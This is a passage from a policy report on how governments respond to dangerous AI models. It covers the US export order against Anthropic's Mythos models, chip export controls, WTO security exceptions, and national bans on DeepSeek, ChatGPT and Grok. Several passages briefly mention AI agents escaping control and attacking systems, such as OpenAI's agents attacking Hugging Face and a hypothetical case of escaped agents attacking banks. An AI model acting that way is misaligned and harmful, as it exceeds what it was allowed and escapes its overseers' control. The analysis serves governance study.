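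Many critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection. An administration official said Anthropic was singled out because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. That explanation is at least consistent with how the government treated OpenAI two weeks later.

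### Allies without access

In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. The EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. The order also shut out foreign AI safety institutes. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so the order cut off one of the few bodies outside the US that could have given an independent opinion on the jailbreak.

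In one respect, the partial relief of 26 June was harder on allies than the shutdown. Until then, nobody outside Anthropic had access to Mythos 5. Afterwards, a listed American company could use it to look for flaws in widely used software, while a European company running the same software could not. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Anthropic was still negotiating over its international Glasswing partners when the controls ended.

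European politicians mostly concluded that they needed their own AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, warned against relying too much on American providers, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune. The European Commission's reaction was much milder. It wanted the controls to be non-discriminatory, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

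These reactions were speeches, and none of the governments seems to have taken countermeasures. They had little to retaliate with, and restricting other American AI services, the obvious step, would have hurt their own companies. Building a national alternative takes years. In the meantime, some G7 countries discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners" would keep access to the most capable models. Chatham House expects this to increase fears of a security gap between members and non-members, and Barbados would presumably be a non-member.

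Critics also argued that the order would help Chinese developers of open-weight models. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, makes a version of this argument in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He recalls that strict American controls on night vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop substitutes. He is equally doubtful about weak controls, because they let the technology reach China and Russia.

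His history makes a long-term gain for China plausible, but nobody appears to have measured one from this episode. Eighteen days is too short for most companies to change suppliers, and customers who lost Fable 5 could easily move to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI. The damage to confidence may last longer. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, expects customers to conclude that Washington could also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google. A company that draws this conclusion has a reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, and several of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

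### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI called this limited release a short-term step, and ordinary customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol by the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July.

OpenAI does not appear to have received an "is informed" letter. Formally, it followed a recommendation. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, but compliance was explicitly voluntary. However, OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its two best models in one evening. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal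 to limit the dissemination of the models".

The same pressure could lead companies to follow an international recommendation. If a UN body advised limiting a new model to vetted users and the US government passed the advice on, a company that remembered the June order would probably comply without being ordered to. But this would work only when the US government agreed with the advice, and the company would be responding to that government rather than to the UN.

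### Whether a declaration would have restrained or justified the order

The June order was much faster than anything the EU has done with its power to recall a model. Lutnick did not have to prove a breach of the law, consult other departments or persuade a judge, and one company could carry out the whole measure. Because the order did not require those steps, outsiders still cannot tell whether it was necessary.

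The order was also poorly targeted. It restricted foreign access, but the hazard was that anyone, including an American, might use Fable 5 to attack computer systems. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, a criminal in Ohio could have kept the model while a hospital in Lyon lost it. An order aimed at the hazard would have required Anthropic to block the technique for everyone, or to limit the model to vetted defenders in any country until it had done so. Export law is a poor basis for such an order because it applies only when something goes to a foreign country or a foreign person.

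The next order of this kind might not take a model offline for Americans. Developers now have a strong commercial reason to build nationality checks, so that they can keep their American customers under another order. Only foreign users would then lose access, and the government would face much less domestic pressure to lift the restriction quickly.

An AI body with the WHO's powers would probably not have declared an emergency on 12 June, because nobody had shown any harm across borders and experts disagreed about whether the jailbreak mattered. Without an emergency, the body would have had no recommendation to compare the American order with. A standing duty to explain, like the one in Article 43 of the health regulations, would have been more useful. It would have obliged Washington to give its reasons within 48 hours, by the evening of Sunday 14 June. The stated reason became public a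 day after that, through a copy of the letter that Reuters had seen. Washington might have kept most of its reasons secret, but even a partial explanation would have given the EU and Britain something specific to respond to, for example by asking for hospitals and safety institutes to be exempted.

If the body had instead declared an emergency over models with Mythos's abilities and advised governments to restrict them, Lutnick could have cited this as evidence of an unacceptable risk. It would not have fixed the weakest part of his legal case, because an international body's finding cannot make the use of a model an export under American law. The declaration would have helped him more politically than legally. Allies might have accepted the shutdown as part of a common response, and it would have been harder to keep claiming that the order was part of a vendetta against Anthropic.

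That benefit carries a risk, because if the advice had said only that governments should restrict access to dangerous models, the ban on foreigners would have complied with it. Washington could then have claimed to be following an international body while taking a measure that hurt its allies. To restrain governments as well as support them, the advice would have to recommend the same limits for users of every nationality, continued access for defenders and safety institutes abroad, and a specific test for ending the restriction. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". Six days after he sent it, the four members of Congress were still asking what criteria he would use to lift the order and who in the administration would decide.

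## Chip export controls as an emergency reaction

An AI emergency declaration could prompt a government to ban AI chip exports, much as many governments closed their borders after the WHO's declaration in January 2020. By late April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had also restricted exports of masks, medicines or similar goods, mostly to keep scarce supplies for their own people. A chip embargo would instead aim to keep chips from others, and few governments could impose one, because advanced AI chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

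The US has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 without any international declaration. The effects of those controls are the best guide to what an embargo would do.

### The US controls since 2022

In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its two most capable chips to China. The department did this in a private letter of the kind it later sent Anthropic. On 7 October it issued general rules covering chips above a certain performance level and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips that stayed just inside the limits. Commerce extended the rules to those chips in October 2023, and in December 2024 it added the fast memory that AI chips need.

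The "diffusion rule" of January 2025 extended chip controls to almost the whole world. It would have let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept China shut out. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

Policy on individual chips changed just as quickly. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. By August President Trump had agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December he approved sales of the much more powerful H200. In late 2026 vetted Chinese companies could buy both chips, subject to a 25% US tariff, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. On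 17 November Nvidia announced an end to the permitted sales without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

A day earlier, Commerce had issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Companies that could not legally buy these chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres that use American AI chips must check their customers more strictly, according to wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. The rule came out in the week of Trump's trip to China, after the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly accused Commerce of holding up tighter controls.

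The stated reasons for these controls were military uses of AI, China's progress and smuggling. Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it (Taipei Times, 2023). An older statute had expired, so for years before 2018 the regulations depended on a national emergency that presidents renewed annually. Under the 2018 Act, they no longer require even a domestic emergency.

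An international declaration would therefore give Washington a reason to act but no new power to do so. That reason might settle an argument inside a divided administration, or help persuade the Netherlands and Japan, whose export controls on chipmaking equipment the US needs.

### China's countermeasures

China has responded by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, a day after the US tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

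China's broadest controls came on 9 October 2025, ten days after the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China added five more rare earths and, for the first time, claimed control over foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the US has long used the same method for chips. China also planned to review case by case any exports meant for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Because China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, these rules could have stopped factories far from the US.

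China's October rules have barely operated. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused them for a year and the US paused its blacklist extension. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The April 2025 licences remain in force.

The American rule of 16 November tested this truce. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that US officials prepared for retaliation, and China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion". But eight days later, Beijing extended its suspension of the 2024 mineral ban until 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses that general licensing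 and a ban on exports for American military use continue.

The US and China both have embargoes they could impose or revive within days. Which one an AI emergency would trigger probably depends on which country's model caused it. If a Chinese model were responsible, the US could stop chip sales and China could respond with a mineral embargo. If an American model were responsible, as in July 2026, withholding American chips from China would make little sense, and a Chinese mineral embargo would be more likely.

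### Why an embargo works too slowly

A chip embargo limits how much computing power a country can add, but it doesn't remove the chips already there, which usually work for several years. If criminals were using a stolen model on 100 chips to attack hospitals, blocking the next shipment would leave all 100 running.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At the H100's 2025 price of roughly $31,000, that would buy about 75,000 chips, though the total may include other equipment. The 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run in the earlier example would take 10,000 H100s about two weeks at the efficiency typical of large runs (the theoretical minimum is six days). A developer with less than a seventh of one quarter's deliveries could therefore start and finish that run after an embargo began.

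People also get around embargoes. Wallstreet-online describes a US indictment in which smugglers allegedly used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers so that the real servers could go to China. The Indian Express cites research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. That evidence is indirect, but it fits earlier claims by US officials. A hurried embargo would presumably be easier to evade than rules that officials have spent four years refining, and debating it openly would give buyers time to stock up.

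If the suspect developer rents its chips, the data centre can close its account within minutes, which could stop an attack or a training run the same day. The November rule goes some way towards this by making data centres examine their customers, but it mainly affects who gets chips in future. An emergency order would need to name the account to be closed, while the November rule seems to reach well beyond any particular suspect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, complained that it "sets everyone back in China".

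Stopping chip shipments is better suited to an emergency that develops slowly. Suppose a government refuses to halt a project that others consider dangerous, and the developer is still waiting for 50,000 chips it needs. An embargo might delay the project by months, which could be long enough to negotiate inspections.

### Articles XI and XXI

A chip embargo also conflicts with trade law unless an exception covers it. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports to one another through quotas, licences or other measures. The ban covers licences that officials normally refuse, but not duties or taxes. China abolished its export quotas on rare earths after losing a WTO case under this rule in 2014.

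Article XI has its own exception for temporary limits that relieve a critical shortage at home. That exception suited face masks in 2020, but not chips that a country has in plenty and wants to keep from a rival. Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, seems more promising for AI safety, but a WTO panel would ask whether a milder measure could have achieved the same protection and whether the embargo discriminated unfairly between countries.

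Governments would therefore prefer Article XXI, the security exception (reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and other supplies for a military establishment, or if the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The military category could cover chips bound for a Chinese army laboratory without any emergency, but it would be a stretch to apply it to chips bound for a bank in Malaysia.

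Article XXI also protects actions that a state takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace. A chip embargo ordered by the Security Council would therefore be lawful under the GATT. A recommendation to impose an embargo would create no such obligation, so a state that followed it would probably have to prove an emergency in international relations.

### What the 2019 panel meant by an emergency

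A WTO panel first interpreted Article XXI in April 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia replied that only it could judge its own security and that the panel had no jurisdiction. The panel rejected that argument, but Russia still won the case.

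1. The panel decides for itself whether an emergency exists. An emergency can be armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". Political and economic quarrels do not qualify unless they raise defence, military or public order interests.
2. The state must have acted during the emergency.
3. It must explain which essential security interests are at stake. The less the emergency resembles war or a breakdown of public order, the more specific the explanation must be.
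4. The measure must be plausible as protection for those interests. It fails only if it is too remote from the emergency or unrelated to it.
5. The state then decides for itself whether the measure is necessary.

Russia did little to explain itself and at one point described the situation only as a hypothetical. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was so close to war. It cited as evidence a 2016 UN General Assembly resolution that recognised the situation as involving armed conflict, and other countries' sanctions on Russia.

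Under this reading, an AI attack that shut down payments and hospitals across a region could well count as general instability, but the attack on Hugging Face could not, because it did not disturb public order anywhere. The panel also considered responsibility for the emergency irrelevant, so a country whose own developer had caused an AI disaster could cite that disaster as grounds for withholding chips from others.

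### The stricter rulings of 2022

Two panels applied the same words in ruling against the US in December 2022. One case concerned US tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), the US maintained that it alone could judge its security, and did not argue that there had been an emergency until its closing statements. Its evidence included statements by G7 leaders and the chair of an OECD ministerial meeting about excess production capacity. The panel did not find that this amounted to an emergency in international relations (WTO, 2022).

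The other case concerned a rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled "China". The panel accepted that the US and other members were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong. It still ruled that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity", as The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022) reported. The panel required something close to a breakdown in relations between states.

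That is a problem for AI because an accident can be an international emergency without being an emergency *in international relations*. If governments respond by sharing logs and holding joint calls, their relations are working well. A trade lawyer's post, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), argues that the US already meets the test of "heightened tension or crisis", but acknowledges that this may be a minority view. That argument would be hard to defend for US–China relations in late 2026, when Trump and Xi were about to hold their fourth meeting of the year and Washington had just licensed $2.4 billion of chip sales.

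Losing at the WTO would do the US little harm. The US holds that the WTO has no authority to review national security measures, a position its trade office restated after the steel ruling (USTR 2022). It also appealed the steel decisions, which put them on hold indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the US blocked the appointment of new judges. In *Appeals After the Appellate Body*, Pahis (2024) describes a growing queue of stalled appeals and notes that WTO remedies apply only to the future. A six-month emergency embargo would be over long before any remedy was available.

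China's complaint about the chip controls has stalled at an earlier stage. China requested consultations, the first step in a dispute, on 12 December 2022, claiming breaches of Article XI among other rules. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending, with no entry after February 2023, and China appears never to have asked for a panel. If China won, the United States would probably appeal, and the case would join the queue of other appeals. Beijing may also not want a ruling that narrows the security exception, since it would need the same exception to defend its mineral controls.

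### How a declaration would change the legal argument

A declaration would help a state most at the first step of the 2019 test. The panel relied on a General Assembly resolution to establish how serious the situation was, and a finding by a widely supported AI body could serve a similar purpose. Its wording would matter, because the steel case suggests that "serious concern" is not enough. A declaration that described attacks on power grids, public disorder or a risk of military confrontation would be much better evidence than one that called a model dangerously capable.

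If the declaration expired after three months, a state that kept its embargo would have to show by other means that the emergency had continued.

If the same declaration advised governments not to restrict trade, it would weaken a defence under Article XXI less than it might seem, because the state judges necessity for itself. The advice could still undermine the argument that the embargo was a plausible response, especially if the experts had explained that the model was already running and new chips were irrelevant. A state that quoted the finding but ignored the advice would also find it harder to show good faith. Under Article XX, the advice could defeat the defence, because it would suggest that milder measures were available.

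A declaration that clearly advised against embargoes would probably make most of them harder to defend, while one that didn't mention trade would make them easier to defend. Drafters should therefore not leave trade out to avoid an argument. The advice would have a mostly diplomatic effect while appeals cannot be resolved, but other governments could still use it when deciding whether to join an embargo.

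### Separating a targeted limit from an overreaction

There is a serious case for chip limits as a safety tool because officials can count chips far more easily than they can judge what a model will do. The treaty drafts rely on chip tracking for the same reason. Amodei has publicly supported export controls on China, although his company, Anthropic, competes with the developers they restrict.

The existing controls are a poor model for an emergency. They slow Chinese developers but leave American ones free to buy as many chips as they can afford, and an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The reversals over the H20 also make the security argument look negotiable. The 2019 panel warned states against relabelling trade interests as essential security interests, and taking a share of the revenue from a restricted chip invites the suspicion that the government has done so. Officials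 can sensibly allow older chips while blocking the newest, but this doesn't explain why the government needed a payment.

An emergency limit would be easier to defend if it met the conditions in the middle column.

| Question | Targeted limit | Overreaction |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access? | The developer or data centre linked to the danger | Every buyer in a country |
| Can it work in time? | The dangerous work needs chips that have not arrived, or rented computing that a provider can cut off | The model already runs on chips that its user owns |
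| Has anyone tried a milder step? | The developer and its government have refused to stop the work | Nobody has asked them |
| Would an ally face the same limit? | Yes, on the same evidence | No, only a rival would |
| When does it end? | On a fixed date, or after a stated test | When the government chooses |

If a Chinese developer's agents escaped and attacked foreign banks, and the developer refused to suspend them, the US could hold back chips bound for the developer's data centres and tell cloud companies under US jurisdiction to close its accounts for 30 days. It could publish its evidence and restore access once outside investigators confirmed that the agents had stopped. A ban on all chip sales to China, Malaysia and Singapore would also affect hospitals and universities, probably bring back the rare-earth controls, and leave the agents running on the chips the developer already had.

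## National bans on foreign AI services

Almost any government can ban a foreign AI service on its own territory, whereas few could impose a chip embargo. Several have banned such services since 2023, under ordinary laws on privacy, online content or the security of government computers. The bans in the table were not responses to an AI emergency, so they are only indirect evidence of how states would block a foreign service during one. The waiting time starts at the trigger in the second column.

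| Ban | Trigger | Legal basis | Time to ban | Scope | How it ended | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT (2023) | Data breach on 20 March | EU privacy law | 10 days | The whole service | Access returned on 28 April, after 29 days | Privacy notices, ways to opt out of training, an age check |
| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | Regulator's questions on 28 January | EU privacy law | 2 days | The whole service | Still in force in March 2026 | Removed its app from Italian stores before the order |
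| South Korea, DeepSeek (2025) | Regulator's questions on 31 January | A recommendation that DeepSeek accepted | 15 days | New app downloads | Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days | Korean privacy policy, a way to opt out of training |
| Australia, DeepSeek (2025) | DeepSeek's sudden popularity in late January | Security rules for government bodies | About 2 weeks | Federal government systems and devices | No end date | Nothing known |
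| Indonesia, Grok (2026) | Sexualised images of real people | Probably a 2020 regulation on online services | 1 to 2 weeks | Grok, for the public | Access returned around 31 January, after 3 weeks | Written promise of safeguards |
| Malaysia, Grok (2026) | First formal notice about such images, 3 January | Communications law, including Section 233 | 8 days | Grok, but not the social network X | Access returned on 23 January, after 12 days | Extra safeguards, with few public details |
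| US, DeepSeek (2026) | Fear of data reaching China | Homeland Security's authority over civilian agencies | About 21 months after DeepSeek became famous | Civilian agencies' systems | No known end date | Nothing known |

### Italy's orders against OpenAI and DeepSeek

Ten days after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' personal data and chat queries, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against OpenAI. Its president acted alone, and its board ratified the order nine days later. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the grounds for the order: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about people and did not check users' ages.

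The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A chatbot has to process a question to answer it, so the order amounted to a ban. OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy.

OpenAI asked for a meeting within four days. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then listed nine measures. If OpenAI completed seven of them by 30 April, the ban would then be suspended. The seven included a notice about training data, tools for objecting and an age check based on what users declared. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023). The order also improved the service outside Italy, because OpenAI gave all European users its form for opting out of training, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes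 and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China, citing a possible high risk to millions of people in Italy (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *IA* (2025)). DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. The Garante found that the website still worked, and on 30 January it banned the processing of Italians' data. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), cites a privacy policy "updated as of 5 December 2025", a date ten months after the order, which suggests that the order was written in haste.

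Unlike the ChatGPT order, the DeepSeek order listed no conditions for lifting it. DeepSeek had denied that the law applied, so the Garante had little to negotiate about. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) noted that the ban was still in force fourteen months later. OpenAI wanted its European customers back, while DeepSeek claimed not to want Italian customers. Companies would probably differ in the same way in their response to a recommendation to suspend a service.

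### South Korea's recommendation to DeepSeek

South Korea got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads without ordering it to. The Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025 and began its own tests of the service. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted it had paid too little attention to national privacy laws when it launched. The commission expected repairs to take a long time and recommended a suspension in the meantime. DeepSeek stopped new downloads on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). The Korea Times (2025) reported that the commission believed this was the first time DeepSeek had suspended the service voluntarily. The Chinese government still urged "relevant countries" not to politicise technology.

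DeepSeek may have agreed partly because it had little to lose by complying. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. The commission only advised users not to enter personal information. The recommendation slowed the service's growth but did not end the privacy risk that worried the regulator.

In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano, a company owned by TikTok's parent ByteDance, without their consent. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts. Under Korean law, a company that accepts such recommendations within ten days is treated as having received an official correction order and must report on its progress (Radio Free Asia, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). A similar arrangement could be useful for AI, with an international body recommending a measure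 and national law making it binding on any company that accepts it.

DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy, let users keep their data out of training and restored downloads on 28 April. At that point the commission had not confirmed that DeepSeek had deleted the prompts, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission did not close the case until 27 November, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. Deletion, like a training pause, is harder to check from outside than a privacy policy.

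### The blocking of Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also available on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users used it to produce sexualised images of real women and children. The first countries to block it were Indonesia, on 10 January, and Malaysia, a day later, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026).

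Malaysia's communications regulator had sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards (TechNode Global, 2026). The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, found X's answers unsatisfactory. He limited the block to Grok rather than all of X, and told reporters that its length would depend on how far X complied with Malaysian law (Bernama). The regulator met X on 21 January and lifted the block two days later, according to *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (Wong, 2026).

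Indonesia restored access at the end of the month based on a written commitment from X. A senior official, Alexander Sabar, called this commitment the basis for further evaluation and "not the end of the monitoring process", according to MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reported that he described X's new measures as "layered", but this description gives outsiders very little information about whether the problem was fixed.

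A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, describes the blocks as conditional and corrective. That description seems fair, because both governments blocked one product, named the fault and gave the company a reason to fix it. They did not publish a test as precise as Italy's seven measures, so it was largely up to officials to decide when X had done enough.

### Bans in late 2026

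On 4 February 2025 Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. Under Department of Home Affairs guidance, the department's head can issue such directions after taking technical advice, and agencies must obey. This kind of ban needs little law because a government is telling its own staff what software to use. Global Trade Alert's *Australia* classes the order as a procurement restriction.

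The US took a similar step on 19 October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, along with tools that other companies had built with them, according to Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026). Blaze Media's *Homeland Security just BANNED this popular AI from the government* (2026) reports that the defence department and the director of national intelligence then issued their own bans.

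The order came three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face but was not a response to that attack. The stated worry was that sensitive data could reach Beijing, as *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026) also reported. That worry applies much more to DeepSeek's online service than to an open-weight copy running on an agency's own computers, which need not send anything to China. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other security flaws, a risk that would apply to local copies too.

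Responses to the agent incidents were mostly milder than a ban. The European Commission sent questions, and several American banks restricted their own agents, according to Head Topics' *U.S. Banks Tighten AI Agent Security Following OpenAI Outages*. A smaller government may have blocked a service without attracting much attention, but the incidents do not seem to have led to anything like the travel bans of 2020. This may be because OpenAI's public products had not caused the harm, or because many governments and companies depended on them.

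### Whether bans spread

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT led other European regulators to investigate the service, but apparently none blocked it. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened inquiries that spring. The EU's board of privacy regulators discussed the Italian order and set up a joint task force. Three years later, the Cross-Border Data Forum could find no final decision about ChatGPT's launch period other than Italy's.

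With DeepSeek, it is harder to tell whether countries copied one another or reacted to the same events. Italy asked its questions on 28 January 2025 and South Korea asked its own on 31 January. Australia issued its ban on 4 February. All three could have been reacting to the same headlines. The Korean regulator knew that other governments had blocked the app but recommended a suspension instead. It also described cooperation among regulators prompted by DeepSeek, which suggests that they were sharing information more than copying one another's measures.

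The timing of the Grok bans looks more like copying, because the Philippines announced its ban on 15 January, five days after Indonesia. But Malaysia had sent both of its notices before Indonesia acted, so it did not get the idea of intervening from Indonesia. Indonesia's example may have made it easier for Malaysia to take the final step of imposing a ban. The countries lifted their bans almost as close together as they had imposed them. The Philippines had lifted its block by 26 January, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

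The only clear copying between governments was within Australia. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* follows the federal ban on DeepSeek and cites the federal finding of "an unacceptable level of security risk". The South Australian Government repeats that finding almost word for word, and the Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet (2025) cites the federal ban when announcing its own. These states did not have to examine DeepSeek themselves because a body they trusted had already published a conclusion.

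An international emergency declaration could have the same effect on governments that cannot test a model. If the declaration called a named service an unacceptable risk, many of them might ban the service based on that phrase. If it instead described one dangerous function and recommended that the company disable it, they would have a narrower measure to copy. States within one federation trust each other's security advice far more than most countries trust one another's, so this is a guess about the direction of the effect, not its size.

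### How far these cases can stand in for an emergency

The privacy and content cases are good evidence that governments can act against a foreign AI company before they finish investigating. Italy acted against DeepSeek in two days, far faster than the EU's AI Office moved after the July attack. The cases also show that a company will often change a product to regain a market.

These bans are weaker evidence about how a safety ban would end. The Garante could tell OpenAI exactly what to publish, and OpenAI could do it within weeks. After an agent escape, the developer may not know how to prevent another one, in which case a regulator could not specify what the developer must do. A ban without conditions the developer can meet would probably last longer, as Italy's ban on DeepSeek has, or end under pressure from users before the fault is fixed.

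Privacy law is also an awkward tool for a safety emergency. It would work if a compromised service were leaking data, because the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure. But if a model were giving good instructions for making a pathogen, a privacy regulator would have to find an unrelated privacy violation to act.

Italy might not be able to repeat its 2023 order against OpenAI. The Garante fined the company €15 million in November 2024, but Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March. OpenAI had by then set up its only EU establishment in Ireland, so the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to the Irish regulator before deciding it. The judgment did not concern the 2023 ban. The GDPR still lets a national regulator take urgent provisional measures on its own territory, but for three months at most. A single EU country would therefore find it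 harder to impose a lasting ban on a company with an office in Dublin than on one with no European office, such as DeepSeek in January 2025.

The Irish regulator has also come closer than the others to stopping training. In June 2024, after talks with the regulator, Meta agreed to pause plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and it did not resume them for nearly a year. In August 2024, the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using such posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both companies could still train on other data, so neither case is a precedent for halting a training run.

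### What trade and telecommunications law allows

The market access rules in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO's treaty on services, apply only to services that a country has promised to open. Many members, including the EU, have made broad promises about data processing and other computer services, but it is unsettled whether these cover chatbots. In 2005, when Antigua challenged American restrictions on online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that completely blocking a service covered by such a promise counts as a quota of zero. Bans on using a service on government devices largely fall outside these rules because the treaty exempts government purchasing from them.

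Article XIV of the GATS makes exceptions for measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, to protect life or health, or to enforce laws on matters such as privacy and safety. Italy could rely on privacy and Malaysia on public morals. In an AI emergency, a country would most naturally rely on public order, but a footnote limits that exception to "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. As with the security exception, attacks on hospitals and payment systems would probably qualify, but the break-in at Hugging Face probably would not.

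Under Article XIV a panel judges whether the measure was necessary, whereas under the security exception the state largely judges this for itself. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body held that the US did not have to negotiate with Antigua before restricting its services, because the outcome of talks was uncertain. This helps a government that needs to act quickly. But the US still lost, because it could not show that it applied the same restrictions to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. A country that blocked OpenAI because its agents could escape, while ignoring the same weakness in a domestic developer's agents, would face the same objection.

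An emergency declaration could help a government prove that the threat was serious, as it could with a chip embargo. But if the declaration recommended suspending only one feature, such as a model's ability to run code, that would weaken the case for a full ban.

Telecommunications law is far more permissive. Nearly every country belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Article 34 of its constitution lets a member cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Article 35 lets a member suspend international telecommunication services, generally or only for certain connections and kinds of traffic, if it immediately notifies the other members through the Secretary-General.

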